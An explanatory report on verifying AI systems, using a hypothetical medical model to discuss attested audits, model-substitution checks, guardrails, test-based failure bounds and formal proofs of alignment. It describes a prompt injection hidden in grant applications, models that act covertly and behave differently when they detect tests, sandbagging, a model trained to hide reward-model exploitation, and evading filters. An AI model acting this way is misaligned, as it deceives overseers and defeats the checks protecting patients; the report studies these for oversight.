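The questions can also mislead the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers applicants who hide instructions to an AI reviewer in white text. An enclave could correctly attest that the approved model read the unaltered application and gave it top marks. The paper therefore adds a step that strips out hidden text and records what it removed. It also notes that "remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

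### Checking that patients get the tested model

A test of Heron is of little use to patients if Larkfield serves them a different model. In the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave that answers users downloads the signed test result from the public log. It then hashes the weights that Larkfield loads and shuts down if the hash differs from that of the tested weights. Each answer comes with a signature that covers the question, the answer, the weights' hash and the test score. A patient who received dangerous advice could give the signed answer to the regulator as evidence that Heron wrote it.

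Without an enclave, an outsider has to infer the model's identity from its answers, which is harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company can save money by secretly serving a smaller or quantised model. They trained classifiers to tell the text of four full-precision models from that of 8-bit copies, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name does not help, since a quantised copy gives the same name and a company can instruct any model to claim another one. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

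Newer statistical tests do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect a company that sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, using a few hundred requests that cost a few cents. It also stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services it checked. But the tester needs the model's weights to score the answers locally, and Larkfield would not want to hand over Heron's.

A verifier who does have the weights can recompute the answers. A model chooses tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If Larkfield reveals the seed, the verifier can repeat the choices and should get almost the same tokens. *DiFR* (2025) uses this method to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of one long answer, at no extra cost to the company.

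Both sides must draw their random numbers in exactly the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of software that skips the draw when only one candidate token remains. If the verifier's software still makes that draw, the two sequences of random numbers stop matching, and an honest answer can look false.

Results can also depend on the type of chip. In its developers' own test, *EigenAI* (2026) produced identical results in all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, but the scores behind each token differed by about one part in ten million between an A100 and an H100. The developers therefore recommend checking each answer on the same type of chip that produced it.

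Larkfield does not have to give the verifier its weights for this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an enclave on the company's premises that repeats parts of the computation afterwards and releases only the verdict. The regulator would pick answers at random after Larkfield had committed to them, as with segments of training. If a substitute wrote 1% of the answers, 300 checks would probably expose it.

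### Attesting a filter instead of the model

Companies often place a filter around a model to block harmful requests or answers, and an enclave can attest the filter too. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a public program that passes each user's message to a private AI agent and applies a known filter to the agent's inputs and outputs. The enclave signs a hash of the message and the response, along with its own measurement. The user can then confirm that the filter ran, while the developer keeps the agent secret.

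Attesting a filter certifies something different from attesting a model. If Larkfield attests Heron's weights, the regulator knows which model wrote an answer but not whether a filter checked it. If it attests only a filter, the regulator knows that the answer went through the filter, but the model that wrote it could be Heron, last year's version or a competitor's product.

*KNOX* (2026) applies the idea to actions. Whenever an AI agent tries to use a tool, a monitor checks the action against every relevant rule, and the tool runs only if all of them allow it. Some rules are exact. If Heron could order prescriptions, the monitor could refuse any order above 4 grams of paracetamol a day. Unlike a test score, this rule would guarantee that every order stayed within the limit, whatever Heron's goals were.

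Many rules about behaviour are less exact, so KNOX uses a judge to decide whether an action complies with a regulation. The attestation records which judge was used, its input and its output, but experiments are needed to establish whether its decision was correct.

An imperfect filter can still help a lot. If it catches 90% of dangerous answers, patients see a tenth as many. But this assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to Heron's. A model trying to get bad advice past the filter would use wording the filter tends to miss, so the filter would catch less than 90%.

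### From a test score to a failure rate

Suppose Heron had passed all 10,000 questions. If its true rate of dangerous answers is p and the questions are independent, the chance of a clean result after n questions is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result rules out high values of p, because it would then have been very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

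upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A clean result on 10,000 questions bounds Heron's failure rate at 3 in 10,000. If Heron failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. A service that answers a billion questions a day could give 300,000 dangerous answers daily and still be within the bound.

Heron actually failed three times, so the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 7.8 in 10,000, or up to 780,000 dangerous answers a day for a service of that size.

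To lower the bound to one dangerous answer a day, Heron would have to pass 3 billion questions without a mistake. At the prototype's GPU price, generating 200-token answers to them would cost about $720,000, which a large company could afford. But somebody would also have to write 3 billion independent questions and mark the answers very accurately.

It is hard to write 10,000 independent questions. If the auditor wrote 100 questions and had software rephrase each one 100 times, Heron would probably get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as one with 100 questions, and the bound is about 3%.

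The bound also applies only if patients' questions resemble the test. Suppose 2% of real questions come from people with failing kidneys, Heron gives them dangerous advice one time in 50, and the test includes no such patients. Heron would pass every question, but its true failure rate would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000, which is above the bound. The bound is even less reliable for people who try to make Heron misbehave, because they keep trying until something works.

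The auditor could draw the test questions at random from those patients had asked, and an enclave could run them without showing the auditor anyone's medical details. The test would then match actual use, at least until patients' questions changed.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a representative set of questions will mislead the auditor if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose Heron recognises 9,900 of the 10,000 questions as tests and answers those more carefully. Only the other 100 show how it answers patients, so a clean result again gives a bound of about 3%. If Heron recognises every question, the test gives no information about its behaviour with patients.

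There is good evidence that models notice when they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were in a test and more if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

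Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, reported that the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. This figure is probably a minimum, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Both results concern models from 2025, and newer models may well be better at spotting tests.

An agent with access to tools can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows how much an agent can learn from a test environment, but not that the agent behaved better as a result.

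A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities if a high score would delay its release, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) evaluated ten ways of detecting this.

Keeping the questions secret stops a model from recognising a test because it saw them in training, but it can still guess that it is being tested if a question is unusually tidy or the patient in it seems invented. A model can also pass without recognising the test if its bad behaviour depends on a cue that the test happens to leave out, as with some of the models fine-tuned on insecure code.

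### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor who does not know what to look for needs more than a fixed list of questions. Anthropic tried a more open-ended approach in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. For example, the model had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong.

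Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, using interpretability techniques and provoking the model with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

Four teams are too few to show exactly how much access matters, since the teams also differed in their members and methods. But the result counts against tests that report only a score, because they reveal even less than the fourth team could see. That team could read the model's answers and choose its next question accordingly, whereas in the Attestable Audits protocol only the overall result leaves the enclave.

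In principle, an enclave could offer much more by letting auditors examine Heron's activations and search its training data without taking either away. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators already need direct access to the weights for such work. But auditors investigate by following up surprises, and under PySyft both sides must approve each new piece of code. At the pace of the 2024 trial, a hundred successive experiments would take about 45 hours of meetings. Larkfield could approve a broad set of tools in advance, but auditors might then be able to reconstruct too much of Heron from the results.

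### The case for attesting tests anyway

Supporters of attested tests can reply that better test questions are of little use if nobody can trust the results. Attestation prevents several kinds of fraud that would otherwise be easy. Larkfield could not invent a score, test a safer model than the one it sells, or train Heron on the auditor's questions. Attestation would also prevent honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or releasing the wrong version.

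Test questions often leak. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Some of the most important tests also require secrecy because a government may not want to show a company its questions about biological weapons, and a company may not want to send its weights to a government. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

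This reply is convincing up to a point, especially when a model fails a test. If one attested answer recommends a fatal dose, it proves that Heron can give such advice, and Larkfield could not claim that the auditor had used the wrong model. A regulator could refuse a permit on that evidence alone. An attested pass is weaker evidence, for the reasons above.

Larkfield can also choose which attested results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. All 27 scores could have been genuine. Larkfield might not need different versions to do this. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the same 4-bit model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on the multiple-choice questions in three set-ups, a difference they attribute to the random choice of tokens.

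The public log could solve this, because the enclave publishes a statement there when it starts, before anyone loads a model. A regulator could then require Larkfield to explain every run that has no published score. If the questions never leave the enclave, Larkfield cannot rehearse them elsewhere.

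## Proof of alignment: whether a chip could refuse every model without one

Heron's sixth certificate states that Heron will never give a patient dangerous advice. Unlike a test, a mathematical proof could cover every question, as a proof in geometry covers every triangle. If Larkfield could supply such a proof, Heron's chips could check it before running the model. A law could then make every chip refuse any model without one, which would be the strictest version of a hardware requirement.

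### Programs that carry their own proof

Computer scientists worked out how to do this for small programs in the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's program without risk to the computer. They called their method proof-carrying code:

1. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy.
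2. The program's author sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule, and that the proof is about this program and this policy.
4. If the proof is valid, the host runs the program without monitoring it. Otherwise it refuses.

Suppose the policy lets a program write only to memory addresses 1,000 to 1,999. The program takes any positive whole number, divides it by 1,000, and writes to the address that is 1,000 plus the remainder. The remainder is always between 0 and 999, so every write goes to an address the policy allows. This proof covers every positive whole number without testing any of them. If someone changed the program to divide by 2,000, the proof would no longer match the code and the host would reject the program.

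Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. The host had to check each proof only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Generating the proofs was the main practical difficulty.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explains that the host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority. This is the method's main attraction for regulators. With the permits described earlier, a chip checks a signature and has to trust whoever signed, whereas a valid proof is valid even if a dishonest company or a hostile AI wrote it.

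But in this early work, a policy specifies how a program may interact with its host computer, according to *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*. A host could use such a policy to protect its memory, but not to ensure that the program's output helped the people who read it.

### The proposal for AI chips

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested applying the idea to AI in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), his evidence to the US Senate. Hardware would check the safety properties of each piece of software and reject any that lacked them. At first the chip might only look for an authorised producer's signature. Eventually the software would come with a proof of safety. Computers would run only software known to be safe, rather than anything not known to be malicious. Russell wanted the check in hardware because he thought policing the spread of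 software was "essentially impossible".

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) develops the idea in more detail. It uses the term "provably compliant hardware" for devices that check compliance with a formal specification before they act. A GPU of this kind would run only code that carried a proof that it met the GPU's specification. The paper extends this requirement to machines other than computers. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, none of the design software, the data centre's GPUs, the DNA synthesis machine or the drones meant to spread the virus would work without a proof of safety.

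Checking the proof would be fairly easy for a chip. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line proof checker for the MetaMath system that can check proofs in nearly all of mathematics. Checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. A chip that could check a gigabyte of proof per second would need about 17 minutes for a terabyte-long proof, and it could store the result. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI systems write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

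If such a law took effect today, it would shut down every frontier model, because none has a proof of alignment. Russell accepts that a strict standard could do this, writing "so be it" if a company cannot show that its product meets the safety criteria. But he also told the Senate that nobody knows how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. Until somebody writes one, developers won't know what they would have to prove.

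Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary knowledge, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones and expected AI to automate them soon. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, so that expectation looks more reasonable now. For alignment, however, the specification may be the hardest step, and they would leave it to people, with help from AI.

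A chip could not check whether the specification was any good. Larkfield could easily prove that Heron always replies in fewer than 500 words, and a chip that accepted any valid proof would then run the model. So the regulator would have to write the specification, including an exact definition of "dangerous advice".

### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), published a year later, gives the fullest account of what a proof of safety would involve. Its co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper defines a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components.

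| Component | What it is | What Heron might need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | "In any year, Heron's advice has less than a one-in-a-million chance of leading a given patient to take a toxic dose." |
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world | How patients interpret advice, what else they take, and how their bodies process each drug |
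| Verifier | A method that produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | A proof that covers every question a patient could type |

The guarantee can be a proof that the system always obeys the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will not. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate as the verifier does more computation. They want the specification to reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

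Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this effort on the grounds that other engineers already make it. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, though bridge engineers have an easier specification, since everybody agrees that a bridge should stay up. The safety of an AI system can also depend on how people behave, which, unlike the behaviour of steel, may change as they come to trust the system. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make earlier safety figures out of date. Similarly, patients who came to trust Heron might stop asking their pharmacists.

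A mistake in the world model can make a valid proof useless. Suppose the model assumes that patients take only the medicines they mention. Larkfield might then correctly prove that no patient who follows Heron's advice will exceed 4 grams of paracetamol a day. A patient who didn't mention taking a cold remedy containing paracetamol could still be poisoned, even though the chip had checked the proof correctly.

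Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the world model conservative, for instance by assuming that any patient might be taking a cold remedy. This makes the guarantee safer but the system less useful, because Heron would have to recommend lower doses to everyone. They also admit that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally. They cite theoretical proposals for defining them, and suggest using several specifications at once or definitions of harm specific to a particular setting.

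### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that a proof of alignment is impossible in principle, and they often cite Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the formal version. In words, it is:

*Take any property of the functions that programs compute. If some of these functions have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has the property.*

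To "decide" a property means to stop after a finite time with the correct answer, yes or no. The theorem covers only properties of what a program does, meaning which output it gives for each input. It does not apply to properties of how the program is written, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which an algorithm can easily check.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect alignment checker:

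1. Take any program A.
2. Write a program B that runs A, ignores the result, and then tells every patient to take a fatal dose.
3. If A stops, B is dangerous. If A runs forever, B never outputs anything, so it is harmless.
4. Give B to the checker. Its answer reveals whether A stops. Since no algorithm can do this for every A, the perfect checker cannot exist.

This reasoning is sound, and it applies to alignment if we define alignment by a system's behaviour. But it rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, not a proof that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that answers every question with "Ask your pharmacist" never recommends a fatal dose, and the proof takes one line. The theorem also does not stop engineers from designing programs so that proofs about them are easy to find.

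More importantly, a chip that requires a proof only has to check whether a given text is a valid proof, which is a simple mechanical task that the theorem does not rule out. If somebody gave it program B without a proof, it would refuse to run B without working out whether A stops. The drawback is that it would also refuse safe programs if nobody had found a proof for them.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly capable general AI infallibly, completely (approving every safe system) and tractably (in a practical amount of time). The chip lacks completeness, which is probably the easiest of the three for a safety regulator to do without.

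### Finite models and long proofs

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can run for an unlimited time with unlimited memory. Heron has a fixed number of layers and a maximum length for questions and answers, so it always finishes. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that alignment is decidable for such a network if somebody supplies a "judge" function that marks every answer as acceptable or unacceptable. If the input is L bits long, a computer can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge mark each answer.

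Running Heron on every possible question would take too long to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible questions of 1,000 tokens. If Heron has 700 billion weights, Larkfield's 20,000 chips could process about 5,700 such questions a second. The chips would need more than 10⁴⁹⁹⁶ seconds to process them all, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

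A proof can avoid trying every input, as the proof about memory addresses did, but only if the program's structure allows general reasoning. Large neural networks make such reasoning difficult. Many use a simple unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once it is clear which units output zero, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition. But a network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of zero and nonzero units.

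Good software can rule out huge numbers of these combinations at once. In 2017 Katz and others used this approach on networks with 300 units each, from a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. One safety property they examined was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on. The property covers every input within the stated ranges, and it is easy to write down because the inputs are a few numbers such as distance, speed and angle.

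Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. This means that no change below a certain size to one particular picture will alter the label the network gives it. The annual competition for such tools has included VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights. A 700-billion-weight Heron would be about 5,000 times as large. A proof of local robustness would show only that Heron gave the same advice when a patient slightly misspelled a particular question, and that advice could still be wrong. No proof found so far covers everything a frontier language model might say.

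Theoretical results suggest that more effort alone may not solve this. Großmann summarises several of them.

| What somebody wants to check | How hard it is in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Simple properties of networks with ReLU units | NP-complete: no known method is fast for every network |
| Simple properties of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models | EXPSPACE-complete: the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem |
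| Whether a feed-forward network, one that passes data through its layers once, is aligned on every input | NP-hard: at least as hard as the first row |
| The same question for systems that can run any program | Undecidable, as in Rice's theorem |

Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, so they do not show that every network is hard to verify. Sudoku is also NP-complete in its general form, but people can easily solve the puzzles in newspapers. Networks trained to be useful might likewise be easier to verify than the worst case, but nobody has shown this for frontier models.

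These results also weaken the claim that a chip's job would be easy. A single input can show that a network breaks a rule, but a proof that it always obeys has to rule out violations on every input. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that for problems this hard some true statements have no short proof in any system. A chip can check a proof quickly relative to its length, but the proof might be astronomically long.

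The main theoretical argument in favour of proofs comes from Tegmark and Omohundro. They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. This is right in principle, but a safe system's shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down. An unproven model might therefore have no flaw for an attacker to exploit, but a regulator wouldn't know that.

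### The impossibility papers

Several recent papers use these theorems to argue against alignment in general. The most cautious is by Melo and colleagues, who acknowledge that they are restating established theorems. They conclude that developers should build AI systems from components with a proven property, using only operations that preserve it. A revised version of their paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

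This works well for their main example, whether a system always stops. Each layer of a network finishes, so a stack of layers does too. They warn that the guarantee can disappear if someone runs the network in a loop as an agent, and they recommend a fixed limit on the number of steps. It is less clear whether components that each give safe advice will still give safe advice when combined. One component might correctly state that a patient needs two tablets of one brand, and another might correctly give the strength of a different brand. Together, their answers could cause an overdose.

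Melo and colleagues also describe a simple way to guarantee alignment as they define it. A filter runs the judge function on each answer and replaces any answer the judge rejects with a standard one that it accepts. The whole system then always satisfies the judge, however bad the model is. This is a real proof, but its value depends entirely on the judge, and they say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

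*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule, but teaching a model a rule requires a comprehensive set of examples, which only someone with the full list could produce. The argument fails at the last step, because people can produce good examples without the list. A pharmacist, for instance, can recognise dangerous advice without being able to state a complete rule for it. A finite set of examples still cannot guarantee that the model has learned the rule.

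Yao also argues that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of all possible systems, and that finding one is therefore like hitting an infinitely thin target. But a target with zero volume can still be found, just as anyone can write down the number 0.5 even though it takes up no length on the line between 0 and 1. Yao further claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which agrees with the earlier results on neural networks but, like them, is about the worst case. Yao released the paper as a preprint in June 2025 and said that a computer check of the core theorems was still in progress.

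Gumbau Mezquita's paper, also a preprint, extends the argument to AI systems that modify themselves. It uses Rice's theorem and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will stay safe after its next modification. The mathematics seems right, but a chip could treat each modified model as a new program and refuse to run it until a new proof arrived, so it would not need to predict the next version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it is possible to verify a fixed system at one moment, and lists proof-carrying code among the methods that can contain an AI if it gives up some of its freedom to change, a restriction that a regulator would probably consider an advantage.

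The same paper rejects Melo and colleagues' suggestion of limiting AI to finite machines. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the statements true of every finite structure. But Larkfield would need a guarantee only for Heron on certain chips, not for every possible finite machine.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI capable of supervising a general AI would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end. This is a strong objection to having one AI judge another, but a much weaker one to relying on proofs, because a 300-line checker can catch an invalid proof from an AI far more capable than itself.

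### Proving the firmware instead of the model

Supporters of formal verification sometimes point to software that engineers have already proved secure. In *flexHEG*, a talk on secure AI hardware, Dalrymple (2025) cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. He says it showed that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. He thinks this needs no new mathematics, only a lot of work, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 (the formally verified core of an operating system) and verifying them. He is less confident about protecting the hardware from physical and electromagnetic attacks.

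Proving that a chip's firmware is secure is very different from proving that Heron is aligned. The firmware's specification might be that nobody can gain access without valid credentials, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider such a rule quite easy to write. Programmers also wrote the firmware in parts with known purposes, so they can rewrite any part they cannot verify. The proof has to account for mostly the chip. For Heron, nobody has an exact rule for alignment, the weights came from training, and the proof would have to account for every patient.

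Verified firmware would still make attestation, computation counters and licence checks more trustworthy, but it would not verify anything about the model running on the chip.

Most of Dalrymple's own examples of conditions that secure chips might enforce are tests rather than proofs. A chip could keep a model's weights encrypted during training and release them only after the model had passed agreed evaluations. It could also require another AI to search the model for weaknesses first. These conditions are much closer than proofs to what developers can do today, but they have the same limits as any safety test.

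### Narrower proofs for bounded tasks

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans". They suggest starting with properties that are easy to specify, such as secure computers, private communications and reliable infrastructure. If a hostile AI could not break into a power station, its goals would matter less. Verifying these properties could help protect the world from misaligned models, which is a good reason to invest in verification, but it would not give Heron a proof of alignment.

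Their other examples include software that expires on a certain date, runs only in approved places, or stops when its digital tokens run out. These resemble the licences and location checks described earlier.

They also agree with critics that language models look far too messy to verify easily. Their answer, which they call controversial, is that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code with a proof. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls writing such code "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms that they match.

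Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are better than ordinary code at learning but not at running what they have learned. That is plausible for a task such as sorting a list, which has a short exact method, but less plausible for Heron, which has to handle thousands of drugs and the many ways patients describe their symptoms. They also worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can write down most of what it has learned, in which case the method might come too late. Their alternative is for a second AI to extract the knowledge from the first one's weights, but interpretability methods are still far from doing this for a frontier model.

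A more practical option is to require a proof for each important action instead of for the whole model. Suppose Heron can prescribe drugs and is about to order 1 gram of paracetamol every six hours. It would have to attach a short proof that this makes four doses a day, that four doses contain 4 grams, that the limit for this patient is 4 grams, and that nothing else on the patient's record contains paracetamol. A small checker would verify each step and block the order if any step failed. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that such a proof is equally valid whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned.

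The monitor described earlier could enforce a simple dose limit without a proof. Proofs become useful when a rule is too complicated for the checker to work out alone. For example, a rule might require that no combination of a patient's 12 medicines exceed any of several hundred limits at any hour of the week. Heron would do the difficult search for a safe schedule, and the checker would only have to verify the proof.

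This protection covers only what the rule and the record cover. The record may omit paracetamol that the patient bought at a supermarket. Most of Heron's work is conversation, and nobody has a formula for when an answer is too reassuring. The checker probably also belongs in the pharmacy's ordering system, which has the patient's record and can stop the order, rather than on the AI chip, which cannot independently verify what the patient is already taking.
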